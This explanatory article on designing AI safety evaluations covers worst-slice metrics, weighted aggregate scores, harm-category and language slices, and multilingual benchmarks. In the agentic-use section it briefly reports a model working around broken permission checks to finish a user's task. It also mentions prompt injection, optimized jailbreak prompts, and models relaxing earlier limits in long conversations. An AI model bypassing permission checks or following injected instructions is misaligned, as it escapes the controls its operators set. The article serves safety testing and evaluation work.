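# Worst-slice metrics and stratified test designs for AI safety evaluations

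## What a single safety score can hide

A safety evaluation tests how often a language model responds in a way that could cause harm. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and outside researchers run them to compare models. In the simplest form, the tester sends the model a set of written prompts and records one response to each. A grader (a person or a second model) judges whether each response is safe. The failure rate is the share of responses judged unsafe. Testers often summarize the results as one figure for the whole test, the aggregate score, which readers use to decide whether a model is safe enough, or safer than the last one.

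A single safety score can look good even when a model often fails on one kind of request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives an example. Mythos Preview gave a harmless response to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. But on requests about illegal and controlled substances, Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the lower overall score almost entirely to this category.

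### How the test works

The test is "single-turn", meaning that the model responds once to each prompt, with no follow-up. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, it uses 6,000 handwritten prompts on 15 topics from the company's usage policy, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The list of topics had changed slightly by the time of Mythos Preview. Testers ran each model with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons for longer about the request, and averaged the two results.

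A model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero but be useless. The test therefore has a companion set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects to measure over-refusal, the refusal of benign requests. Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of these prompts and Opus 4.6 refused 0.71%.

The grader was itself a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, until Anthropic replaced it with a newer one. Anthropic explained the change in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026). How alarming a 25% failure rate is depends heavily on what the grader counts as a failure. Some answers about drugs aim at harm reduction, which means making drug use less dangerous for a person who will go ahead anyway. Anthropic called the line between harm reduction and enablement particularly hard to draw. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example of a response that crossed that line, in which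 the model declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively, and many of the responses that counted as failures actively discouraged drug use.

Those examples come from later models, so they are only a guide to what Mythos Preview did. Still, it would be a mistake to read its result as one drug recipe in every four answers. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more reliable, since both models were given the same test and Mythos Preview failed more than five times as often.

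### The score as a weighted average

A slice is a defined subset of test cases that the evaluator reports separately, such as one harm category, one language, or one harm category in one language. Suppose that the slices cover the whole test without overlapping. Write wₖ for the share of all prompts that fall in slice k, and pₖ for the failure rate there. The failure rate for the whole test is then

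p = Σ wₖpₖ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where the weights w add up to 1. The aggregate is a weighted average of the slice results, and the weights are simply the proportions in which somebody assembled the prompts. They need not match how often users make each kind of request, or how much harm a bad answer would do.

Mythos Preview's scores by language provide a check on the formula. They were 97.64% in English, 97.90% in Arabic, 97.53% in Chinese, 97.78% in French, 98.01% in Korean, 97.97% in Russian and 98.06% in Hindi. Their unweighted average is 97.84%, which matches the headline figure. Each language evidently had a weight of one seventh, as one would expect if every prompt ran in every language.

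Anthropic did not publish weights for the harm categories, but the formula allows an estimate. When two models face the same prompts, the difference between their aggregate scores is the weighted sum of their differences in each slice. If nearly all of the difference comes from one slice, the other terms can be ignored. An overall gap of 1.43 points and a gap of about 20 points on illegal substances then give that category a weight of 1.43 / 20, or roughly 7% of the prompts.

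This 7% is an inference, and it probably errs on the high side, because "more than 25%" minus "less than 5%" is more than 20 points. Other figures suggest that it is about right:

- Failures on illegal substances cannot outnumber all failures. Mythos Preview failed on 2.16% of prompts overall, so a category in which it failed at least 25% of the time can hold at most 8.6% of them. This limit holds whatever happened in the other categories.
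- Anthropic counted 16 policy areas in the May version of the test. Equal shares would be about 6% each.
- Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 the harmless rate on illegal substances rose by about 10 points and the overall rate by 0.55. If nothing else had moved, the share would be 5.5%. Other categories did move somewhat, so this is only a rough check.

If the share is 7%, 700 of every 10,000 harmful prompts concern illegal substances. With the failure rates rounded to 25% and 5%, Mythos Preview fails on 175 of these and Opus 4.6 on 35. On the other 9,300 prompts, Mythos Preview fails on about 41 (0.44%) and Opus 4.6 on about 38. About four fifths of Mythos Preview's failures therefore come from 7% of the test, and outside that category the two models fail at nearly the same rate.

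Now keep the behaviour of both models exactly as it is and change only the share of prompts about illegal substances.

| Share of prompts about illegal substances | Mythos Preview, harmless responses | Opus 4.6, harmless responses | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.31% | 99.55% | about 0.2 |
| 7% (inferred) | 97.84% | 99.27% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 94.65% | 98.67% | about 4 |

With a share of 1%, Mythos Preview would have scored slightly above Opus 4.6's 99.27%, while at 20% its headline score alone would have raised questions. Anthropic reported a margin of error of ±0.12 points for the 97.84% score, but such a margin covers chance variation for a given mix of prompts, not how far a different mix would move the score.

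The formula also limits how high a slice's failure rate can be for a given overall failure rate. No term in the sum is negative, so wₖpₖ cannot exceed p, and pₖ cannot exceed p / wₖ. With an overall failure rate of 2.16%, a slice holding 7% of the prompts could have a failure rate of up to 31%, and a model could fail on every prompt in a slice holding 2%. If the test had 16 equal categories in seven languages, it would have 112 combinations of category and language, each with less than 1% of the prompts. A model could fail on every prompt in two of those combinations and still score 97.84%.

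### Why the language scores looked fine

Mythos Preview's lowest and highest language scores are about half a percentage point apart, and Anthropic described the differences as minimal. Opus 4.6's scores ranged more widely, from 98.37% in English to 99.71% in Arabic, so on this evidence Mythos Preview seems the more consistent of the two models across languages.

The design of the test explains this. If every language had the same prompts, 7% of the prompts in each language were about illegal substances. If the model failed on a quarter of those in every language, each language's score would drop by about 1.75 points, so the loss would not show up in a comparison between languages. Splitting a test by language reveals only failures that are worse in some languages than in others. This failure shows up when the results are split by harm category. Mythos Preview's failure rate was 0.13% on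 child sexual abuse and exploitation, 0.42% on suicide and self-harm, 1.80% on disordered eating, and more than 25% on illegal substances.

A few months earlier, even the split by category would have missed this weakness, because Anthropic had only just added the category for illegal substances. A kind of request with no prompts in the test has zero weight in the formula, so even a 25% failure rate there would not affect the score. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the test did not have this category and the model scored 99.64%. In the Mythos Preview card, the same unchanged model scored 99.27%, which means its measured failure rate had doubled from 0.36% to 0.73%. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of the test and does not separate their causes, but on the estimates above, the new category could account for most of this increase.

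A second test in the same card comes close to a controlled comparison. Anthropic had built a harder, English-only set of harmful prompts by making the requests less explicit about their intent. This set had no prompts on illegal substances. Mythos Preview scored 99.14% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 99.19%, a difference well within the margin of error. Mythos Preview did better on this harder test than on the ordinary one, which would be odd if both had covered the same topics. Anthropic also attributed this result to the missing category. Without the new prompts on illegal substances, both models would probably have scored about 99.6% on the ordinary test, and readers would have had no reason to ask about drugs.

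Once the category existed, Anthropic could track it across models. It was the weakest area for Opus 4.7 and improved substantially in Opus 4.8. In September it was again the main reason a new model, Fable 5.1, scored lower than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5 (94.67% against 96.34%). Fable 5.1's score was measured without a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. With the claude.ai website's system prompt, it scored 99.53%. The setting in which people use a model can therefore matter as much as the subject they ask about, so evaluators can also slice a test by setting.

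Other tests show the same unevenness. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, tested a range of models on adversarially reworded questions in seven broad risk categories, and the models' ranking changed from category to category. When one model is safer on some slices and another is safer on others, their overall ranking depends on the weight given to each slice, and a tester could reverse it by writing more prompts of one sort.

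### The decisions in designing a test

An evaluator who wants to catch failures like the one in Mythos Preview has to make six decisions, and their order matters because each limits the options for those after it.

Evaluators first choose which harms, languages, settings and combinations of these to treat as separate slices, because a worst-slice metric covers only the slices they define.

The evaluator can then use the worst-slice failure rate, which is the highest failure rate among the defined slices and a counterpart of worst-group accuracy in machine learning. Which slice is worst can depend on what counts as a failure. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, illegal and non-compliant activities had the lowest average rate of unsafe responses of the seven categories, 18.27%, but the highest average rate of violations that a user could readily act on, 13.28%.

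The next step is to decide how many cases each slice needs. Small slices can make a model look safer than it is. If a model fails a quarter of the time and the slice holds twelve independent prompts, about one run in six will show at most one failure.

Few evaluators can run as many cases as they would like in every slice, so they also have to choose an allocation, which is how a fixed total of cases is divided among strata. A stratum is a subset from which the evaluator draws a set number of cases by design, and it is often a slice as well. An allocation that gives a good estimate of the aggregate score may leave too few cases in the rare and dangerous categories to support any conclusion about them.

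The evaluator has to check the results, because the highest of a hundred measured failure rates is likely to be partly due to chance, and a grader may make more mistakes in one language or on one subject than on others.

The last decision is what to report. The Mythos Preview card gives the result on illegal substances in one sentence below the tables, without an exact rate or a count of prompts, so readers have to calculate the 7% themselves. A table with each category's failure rate, number of cases and weight would have shown the problem at once and let readers recompute the headline figure for any other mix of requests.

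## Deciding which slices to test

Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's weakness on illegal substances only because it had just made them a separate category. Test designers have to make such choices before they know where the model fails. They usually start with the kind of harm, but results also vary with who is asking, how long the conversation runs, whether the model can take actions, and how the developer has configured it.

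### Harm categories

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 commercial models against ten written safety policies in May and June 2025. A tool called Aymara AI wrote 25 adversarial prompts for each policy and judged the answers. Contreras removed 24 prompts that the tool had graded inconsistently. On the rest, the average safety score was 73.2%, but scores for individual models in individual policy domains ranged from 8.7% to 100%.

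| Safety domain | Average of 20 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Malicious use | 91.8% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activities | 84.6% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Copyright | 76.6% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% | 43.5% | 95.7% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
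| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average score, 86.2%, but scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation, where no model did better. Command R came last overall with 52.4%, but scored 90.9% on misinformation.

Contreras also ran two analyses of variance on the 200 scores, one grouping them by domain (F = 37.37, with 9 and 190 degrees of freedom) and one by model (F = 1.68, with 19 and 180). Each grouping accounts for a share of the variation equal to df₁F / (df₁F + df₂), which is about 64% for domain and 15% for model. Knowing the domain therefore helps far more in predicting one of these scores than knowing the model.

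Contreras works for Aymara, which sells evaluations of this kind, and the paper also introduces its product. A human rater who could not see the tool's verdicts agreed with 93% of them in a sample of 226, which is more reassuring about the grading than about the choice of prompts. Each score also rests on only 20 to 25 prompts (8.7% is two safe answers out of 23), so the broad order of the domains is more reliable than any single score. That order still depends partly on how the policies define a violation. For example, the privacy policy forbids any content falsely attributed to a real person, but Contreras concedes that developers may regard an imitation of a public figure as satire.

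Test designers draw these categories in different ways. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons with 12 hazard categories in three groups. Physical hazards can injure someone, and nonphysical hazards can lead to crime or other harm. Contextual hazards, currently sexual content and specialized advice, are harmful in some applications but fine in others, so a tester may leave them out.

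A category can be too broad to show a failure on one topic within it. In AILuminate, drug crimes are one of six kinds of nonviolent crime, along with others such as fraud, theft and hacking. If the six kinds had equal shares of the prompts, a 25% failure rate on drugs would raise the whole category's failure rate by only about 4 percentage points. Aymara's policy on illegal activities lists drug manufacturing as one of five examples, which might mean that five of the 25 prompts cover it.

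An evaluator should split a category when the model behaves differently on two parts of it. *Section 8*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card's appendix, reports that Anthropic began to test disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm. On Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, Anthropic later measured failure rates of 4.31% on disordered eating and 0.70% on suicide and self-harm. An equal mixture of the two would have shown 2.5%, which is far from both rates.

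Overlapping slices cause a different problem. Aymara's misinformation policy covers false claims about health, and its policy on professional advice requires a disclaimer on medical advice. A question about a dubious cure could go under either. The models averaged 95.7% under one policy and 53.8% under the other, so the choice of policy could determine whether the same answer passes. Contreras kept the two separate so that users could examine either alone. That is reasonable, but the evaluator needs to assign each prompt to only one policy when calculating the aggregate score. Otherwise the weights add up to more than 1 and some failures count twice.

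The harm in a response may also belong to a different category from the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a defamation prompt that draws a response containing no defamation but offering help with a nonviolent crime. A response might also fit two categories, as when it endorses violence against people of one race and so counts as both hate and violent crime. AILuminate's annotators decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any category, and the benchmark counts the failure under the prompt's category. A high failure rate for defamation therefore means that defamation prompts often draw unsafe responses, but those responses may not be defamatory. A team that responded by training the model not to defame people might not address the actual failures.

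The remedy, which Ghosh and colleagues list among their possible improvements, is to label the prompt and the harm in the response separately. Evaluators should still calculate the failure rate by prompt label, because they know how many prompts were about defamation but have no comparable count of the times a model might have helped with a crime.

### Users and settings

"User group" can mean the people asking or the people under discussion. AILuminate distinguishes two types of asker, both malicious or vulnerable. Naive users ask outright for something hazardous, while knowledgeable users know a little about safety measures and might, for example, pose as safety researchers. Neither type includes expert attackers, who Ghosh and colleagues say would get substantially more unsafe answers. In a preliminary study for the benchmark, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack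 prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automated optimization. A model's score with naive users is therefore weak evidence of how safely it would respond to optimized attacks.

A slice can be defined by the people a text discusses, regardless of who wrote it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is poor at recognizing toxic comments about one demographic group.

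The length of the conversation can matter even more. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.30% of single prompts involving a risk of suicide or self-harm. It behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (± 14 points) of longer conversations on the subject. For child safety, the two figures were 99.90% and 84%.

Part of this gap arises because one slip in any turn makes the whole conversation a failure. But at a failure rate of 0.70% per turn, ten independent turns would produce a slip in about 7% of conversations, far below 40%, so something else must differ. The simulated users in these conversations try to steer the model toward harm. Anthropic's reviewers, reading transcripts from several domains, saw the model sometimes help before it had established what the user wanted and sometimes relax a limit it had already set. Single-prompt tests can't detect the second problem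 because the model has no earlier limit to relax.

Models may even rank differently in the two formats. Of the five Claude models compared, Mythos 5 had the best self-harm score on single prompts (99.67%) and the worst in conversations (54%), although the margins of error are too wide to be sure of its rank in conversations. Anthropic grades the conversations in each risk category against a separate rubric and warns against comparing scores across categories. Readers can therefore use the conversation results to compare models on self-harm, but not to identify a model's worst category.

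Agentic use, in which a model operates software instead of only answering, needs its own slices because the harm doesn't always come from the user's request. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, while the user has asked for nothing wrong. The model can also do something harmful that nobody requested. In internal monitoring, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks to finish a user's task. This and related behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but a list of harmful requests would not cover it however often it occurred. Anthropic reports agents in a separate chapter and divides its prompt injection results into coding, computer use and browsing.

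The system prompt can reverse a comparison between models. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, but Fable 5.1 did better on claude.ai (99.53% against 98.54%). A company that builds on the models without a system prompt would therefore rank them in the opposite order from someone who uses the website. Fable 5.1 was safer on claude.ai, but it also refused 0.34% of the harmless prompts there, compared with none without a system prompt.

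The argument for separating reasoning modes is more modest. Averaging results with and without thinking, as Anthropic does, would turn failure rates of 1% and 5% into 3%. Some models, such as Fable 5.1, only run with thinking, so comparing their scores with another model's average over both modes mixes differences between models with differences between modes. How often failure rates differ this much between modes is an empirical question, but a tester who has run both can answer it by adding a column to the results table.

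### Crossing the dimensions

A model may do acceptably overall in every category and every language and still fail in one category in one language. To detect this, the evaluator has to look at each combination of category and language, and every further dimension multiplies the number of cells. Anthropic's 16 policy areas and seven languages make 112 combinations. Its two settings (with and without the claude.ai system prompt) bring the total to 224 cells, and two reasoning modes would bring it to 448.

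Crossing slices with a setting requires more runs, because the same prompts are run again under each setting, but each cell keeps its size. If the slices are instead crossed with a property of the prompts, a fixed set of prompts is divided into smaller cells. AILuminate's official set has 12,000 prompts, which gives 1,000 for each hazard and about 500 for each combination of hazard and persona. If MLCommons also divided those prompts among seven languages, each cell would have about 71.

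Nobody can act on 448 results, and most would be uninteresting. An evaluator could reasonably report each dimension on its own, then add only the combinations of dimensions that there is a specific reason to include.

One reason to test a slice is the severity of the possible harm. Where a single failure could do grave damage, as with biological weapons or the sexual exploitation of children, a reader will want to know that the model behaves safely in every language and setting, even if there is no particular reason to suspect an exception.

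For less severe harms, there should be a known reason to expect the combination to be worse than its parts suggest. There is one for self-harm in long conversations, because the reviewers saw the model's judgment slip over several turns. There is also one for drug questions without a system prompt, because Anthropic has repeatedly seen the model add procedural detail there and found that the claude.ai prompt substantially reduces it. It is hard to think of a comparable reason for combining copyright with Korean.

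The cell also needs enough cases to support a conclusion, and so does the group it is compared with. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) dropped one property from an analysis of 150 questions because 141 of them had it, which left nine without it for comparison.

Finally, someone should be able to act on a slice's result. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic added language to the claude.ai system prompt to steer the model away from describing self-harm as effective. Anthropic controls that prompt, but it could only encourage developers who use the bare model to add their own safeguards. Results for each setting therefore go to different people with different remedies, which is a good reason to keep them separate.

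These considerations can conflict, most often because the gravest categories have few prompts. Severity should usually take priority, and the evaluator should write more prompts for those categories. For example, testing 16 categories, seven languages and two settings separately gives 25 slices. Crossing the three gravest categories with every language and both settings adds 42. The total of 67 is still a lot, but it is less than a third of the 224 slices in a full crossing, and each crossing has a stated purpose.

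### Fixing the slices before the results

The evaluator should write this list down before looking at any failures. With enough ways to divide a test, some group will look bad by chance, and an evaluator who picks the groups afterwards will pick those. Repantis and colleagues found an example of this in Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to questions about documents. Of 34 candidate properties in one benchmark, 20 were associated with a difference in error rates of at least ten points, but only one of the 20 exceeded a threshold set by randomly shuffling the labels. Its difference was 36 points in the examples used for the search and 5 points in a separate set.

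Choosing slices after seeing the results can also hide a failure. If a model scores badly on illegal substances, an evaluator can merge that slice into a larger category of nonviolent crime, where the failure changes the score by only a few points. The evaluator may not intend to hide anything, since there is usually a respectable reason to merge slices, and that reason looks better once the result is known.

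The evaluator has to fix the rule for defining slices but need not name every slice. Repantis and colleagues wanted to separate long questions from short ones without knowing in advance what counted as long, so they set the cutoff at the median question length, which they calculated without reference to the errors. They do allow errors to suggest slices, provided that those errors come from other examples. Failures in a pilot run or in the previous model are a legitimate source of ideas for the next test.

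### Finding slices that nobody listed

Machine learning researchers met this problem in image classification and call it hidden stratification. A class in the training data, such as "benign lesion", may contain several unlabelled kinds of case, and a model can do well on the class while failing on one kind. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) traces this to two causes. Some subclasses are inherently harder because they resemble another class. Others are merely rare, and training that minimizes the average error gives rare cases little weight.

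Their method, GEORGE, looks for the missing subclasses inside the model:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the broad labels.
2. Run each example through it and record the activations of the second-to-last layer, the numbers from which the model makes its final decision.
3. Compress these long lists of numbers to a few dimensions, so that similar examples lie close together.
4. Within each broad class, sort the examples into clusters. The procedure chooses the number of clusters automatically, splits them further to catch small ones, and discards those that look spurious.
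5. Treat each cluster as a group and measure the model's accuracy on it. The lowest figure estimates accuracy on the worst hidden subclass.
6. Train a new model to do as well as possible on its worst cluster.

An evaluator needs only the first five steps, or four if the classifier already exists. The reasoning is that a model's decision depends entirely on its internal features, so if two subclasses looked identical in those features, the model would perform equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the features separate the subclasses to some degree, and a larger gap implies a clearer separation.

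On four image tasks, the clusters were a useful but imperfect substitute for true labels. Accuracy on the worst cluster differed from accuracy on the worst true subclass by, on average, less than 40% of the gap between overall accuracy and worst-subclass accuracy. For a model with 95% accuracy overall and 75% on its worst subclass, that would be an error of less than 8 percentage points. Standard clustering methods did worse because they tended to miss small clusters, which are often the rare cases a safety evaluator most wants to find. Using too many clusters made the worst-case estimate unstable and too pessimistic.

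An evaluator who has recorded attributes for each case can look for slices to test without looking inside the model. SliceLine, which Svetlana Sagadeeva and Matthias Boehm published in 2021, searches combinations of attributes for groups with high error rates. The search is difficult because there are so many combinations. A combination can require each yes/no attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so ten attributes allow 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 combinations. SliceLine uses linear algebra to make such a search practical.

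Repantis and colleagues ran SliceLine on Haiku 4.5's answers to two tests. In the first, which they built themselves, the model had to find a code by following links between tables, and it got 36% of the questions wrong. SliceLine returned a group with a 95% error rate: questions that needed three lookups instead of one, in neatly separated tables, with the necessary rows not near the end. They had deliberately included the long chain of lookups as a difficulty, so SliceLine had found something real. The second test was a public benchmark, where the model got about half the questions wrong. SliceLine returned a group with a 93% error rate, which combined a short context, a question that shared many words with the text, and few names. Nobody knows whether this pattern is real. Their checks on the benchmark confirmed none of the single properties they tested, but with 115 questions those checks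 could have detected only very large differences.

Other recent work tries to rely less on attributes that somebody thought to record. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for fine-grained differences in performance between language models, and points out that searching metadata works only if the metadata includes the right category. *CB-SLICE* (2026) forms slices from the errors alone, whereas GEORGE clusters right and wrong answers together. On one image benchmark, CB-SLICE was up to about 65 percentage points better than GEORGE at recovering known groups of errors. It works only with concept bottleneck models, which predict human-readable concepts before they predict a label, so an evaluator cannot apply it to an ordinary chat model. The idea of clustering only the failures should be easier to apply to chat models, since a safety test produces a graded list of failures.

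In Zhang and colleagues' method, a program selects a comment that might belong to a slice, a person says whether it does, and the program uses the answer to choose the next comment, usually one it can't classify confidently. They tested this on a public set of toxic comments, using internal features from the open model Llama 3.1. For comments to which readers had reacted with "disagree", 250 labels out of a possible 12,504 were enough to identify members of the slice with 85.8% accuracy. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, were easier, probably because they share vocabulary. With a simpler classifier, the program barely improved on some reaction slices with fewer than 1,000 labels. People had already defined all these slices, so the experiment shows that a program can fill in a slice with relatively few labels once someone suspects it exists. It is weaker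 evidence that the program would find a slice nobody had imagined.

None of these studies searched for failures in how a chat model handles harmful requests, and reading transcripts may still be the better way to find them. Anthropic's policy experts noticed that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak in the voice of an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. A table divided by harm category and language would not have revealed this, because academic framing is neither. Now that the pattern is known, an evaluator can write new prompts with and without the framing and make it a slice in the next test.

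Reading, clustering and searching use only the cases already in the test, so they would miss failures on any topic that has no prompts. Anthropic's harder set, for example, had no prompts about illegal substances.

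## Comparing safety across languages

That set also left out every language but English. With 140,000 prompts, it could reveal very small differences between models in English, but for the other six languages readers have only the ordinary test. The ordinary test gave these results for Opus 4.6 in February 2026:

| Language | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
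|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 99.61% | 0.35% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 99.64% | 0.56% |
| French | 99.72% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 99.72% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.09% |

The failure rate in the first column was 0.89% in English and 0.13% in Arabic, which makes it nearly seven times as high in the language where developers do most of their safety training. Anthropic called the differences in this column minimal, and they are small in absolute terms. It gave no margins of error for single languages, but its margin for all seven together was ±0.05 percentage points, which suggests roughly ±0.1 to ±0.2 for one language. English therefore differs from the other six by more than the margin of error, while many of the gaps among those six could be due to chance.

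The second column offers a possible explanation. Arabic, Hindi and Korean had the most over-refusal and also the best harmless rates (Korean tied with French). This pattern would appear if the model were simply quicker to refuse in those languages, and Anthropic suggests that the balance of caution differs slightly between languages. However, the translated prompts might also have been vaguer than the originals, or the model might have understood them less well. The pattern also differs between Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the same test and did best in English (98.60%) and worst in Korean (97.09%).

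To choose between these explanations, an evaluator has to know how the prompts in each language were produced and what the model did when it did not give a harmful answer.

### Building a language slice

Machine translation is the cheapest way to put the same test prompts into several languages. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) used it to turn 15,000 English prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish, creating M-ALERT, a set of 75,000 prompts including the English originals. They first tried general language models, but these sometimes replied in the wrong language or answered the prompt instead of translating it. They then ran three translation systems on every prompt, used a quality-scoring program to choose the best version, and discarded the 0.2% of prompts for which no version was good enough. Human reviewers rated a sample of the translations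 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Those are easy languages for translation software. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 36% of Malay prompts and 71% of Bengali prompts in samples of 500 that a language model had translated. An evaluator who relied on such translations could easily conclude that a model was safe when it had only failed to understand a garbled request.

Human translation costs more and still needs checking. MultiJail is a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, which its makers described as natively translated. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked native speakers to rate all 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts. The raters found 40 poor or unintelligible and noted problems in another 66. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Explaining how to warm a car is harmless,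 so a model's answer to that prompt doesn't show whether it would help with theft.

An accurately translated prompt may not test for the intended violation in its new setting. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes that included a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer described a violation.

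Adaptation, also called transcreation, deals with such cases by replacing names, laws and institutions with local equivalents while keeping the harmful intent. In Ning and colleagues' procedure, a translation program or language model produces a draft, a second step checks it against the requirements of a safety test, and a model rewrites weak drafts before human annotators review them. The error rates fell to 3% in Malay and 12% in Bengali. Adaptation requires human review, and it makes results somewhat harder to compare across languages. If the English prompt names one bank and the Malay prompt another, the change of bank might explain a difference between the two responses. Adaptation also starts from a list of harms written in English.

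Native authoring can find harms that have no English original. XL-SafetyBench (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt about defrauding tenants through *jeonse*, a Korean system in which a tenant pays a large lump-sum deposit. Translating an ordinary English fraud prompt would not produce it. For each of ten countries, language models with web search proposed local kinds of harm and wrote requests about them, and two native speakers selected the best. An automated attacker then disguised the requests, producing 450 prompts per country. The work took 20 annotators, each of whom had lived in the country concerned for at least 15 years. The prompts differ from country to country, and each language stands for a single country, so the Arabic result covers only Arabic prompts about the United Arab Emirates.

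Matched translations are therefore better for comparing languages, while native prompts are better for discovering local failures. I don't see how one set of prompts could do both.

### Failures confined to one language

M-ALERT has the matched design, and its results include failures that an average by language or by category would obscure. Friedrich and colleagues tested 39 models on it and sorted the results into 32 narrow harm categories. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 responded safely to every English prompt about tax crime but to only 67.7% of the Italian ones. Its scores in German, Spanish and French were between 93% and 99%.

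The model scored 97.8% overall in English and 95.5% in Italian, but these scores don't show which categories account for the gap. The published percentages are consistent with a category of 328 prompts, of which the model failed 106 in Italian. Because that category is about 2% of the test, these failures lowered the overall Italian score by only 0.7 points.

English could also be the less safe language. Llama 3.1 responded safely to 96.5% of German prompts asking for propaganda but to only 55.1% of the English ones. For one prompt, it wrote a fake news article about Donald Trump in English but refused in German. Friedrich and colleagues checked examples by hand and concluded that neither the translation nor the automated grader explained the difference.

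They also counted how often a model's responses to the same prompt were all safe or all unsafe across the five languages. QwQ-32B was safe about 97% to 98% of the time in each language, but its results matched on only 89% of prompts. Friedrich and colleagues argue that one might expect 100%. That seems too strict, because they sampled the responses at random, so a model can answer the same prompt differently even in the same language. Running the English prompts a second time would have shown how much of the mismatch was due to language.

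LinguaSafe covers more distant languages, with 45,000 entries in 12 languages. Its vulnerability score averages how badly a model recognizes harmful content in multiple-choice questions and how often it responds unsafely, so lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.9 in Thai, 7.0 in Arabic, 14.0 in English and 28.3 in Hungarian. GPT-4o also did worst in Hungarian, scoring 30.5, compared with 24.5 in Bengali, which has far less text online. The amount of text available in a language was therefore a poor guide to how safe these models were in it.

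LinguaSafe's scores need more caution than M-ALERT's. LinguaSafe mixes native, translated and adapted material, so some of Hungarian's poor result may come from harder Hungarian prompts. Claude's good results in Arabic and Thai also came with high over-refusal, as in the Opus 4.6 table. Both benchmarks tested models that are now old, so the kinds of failure they found will stay useful longer than the scores.

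### Separating the causes of a gap

Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried to separate the causes statistically. They ran the MultiJail prompts on 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most of them at several levels of randomness in word choice, for a total of 61 configurations. They tested each configuration ten times on every prompt in each of ten languages, collecting about 1.9 million responses.

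Their method comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates a student's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the "student" is a model configuration and a correct answer is a safe one. For configuration j, prompt i and language L, the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The terms are:

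- θⱼ, the general robustness of the configuration, and δⱼL, its own advantage or handicap in language L.
- βᵢ, the hardness of the prompt in English.
- γL, the extra difficulty of the language across all prompts.
- τᵢL, the prompt-specific safety gap, which is whatever extra difficulty this prompt has in this language after the other terms.
- αᵢ, how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

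In a hypothetical example, a configuration has θ = 3 and a prompt has β = 1 and α = 1. The probability of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili adds a general difficulty of 0.3, this falls to 85%. If this prompt also has a gap of 1.5 in Swahili, it falls to 55%. A plain failure rate would show only the total drop from 88% to 55%.

The equation doesn't have a unique solution without further assumptions. For example, raising γ for Swahili by 1 and lowering every Swahili τ by 1 would leave the predicted responses unchanged. Zhang, Patel and colleagues prevent this by setting γ, τ and δ to zero in English, by choosing 40 "anchor" prompts that behave similarly in all languages and holding their gaps close to zero, and by assuming that most other gaps are small. The results depend somewhat on the choice of English as the reference language. When they refitted the model with other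 reference languages, the lists of the 100 largest gaps from two fits typically had about 55 entries in common. This is far more than expected by chance, but any one prompt's gap is still uncertain.

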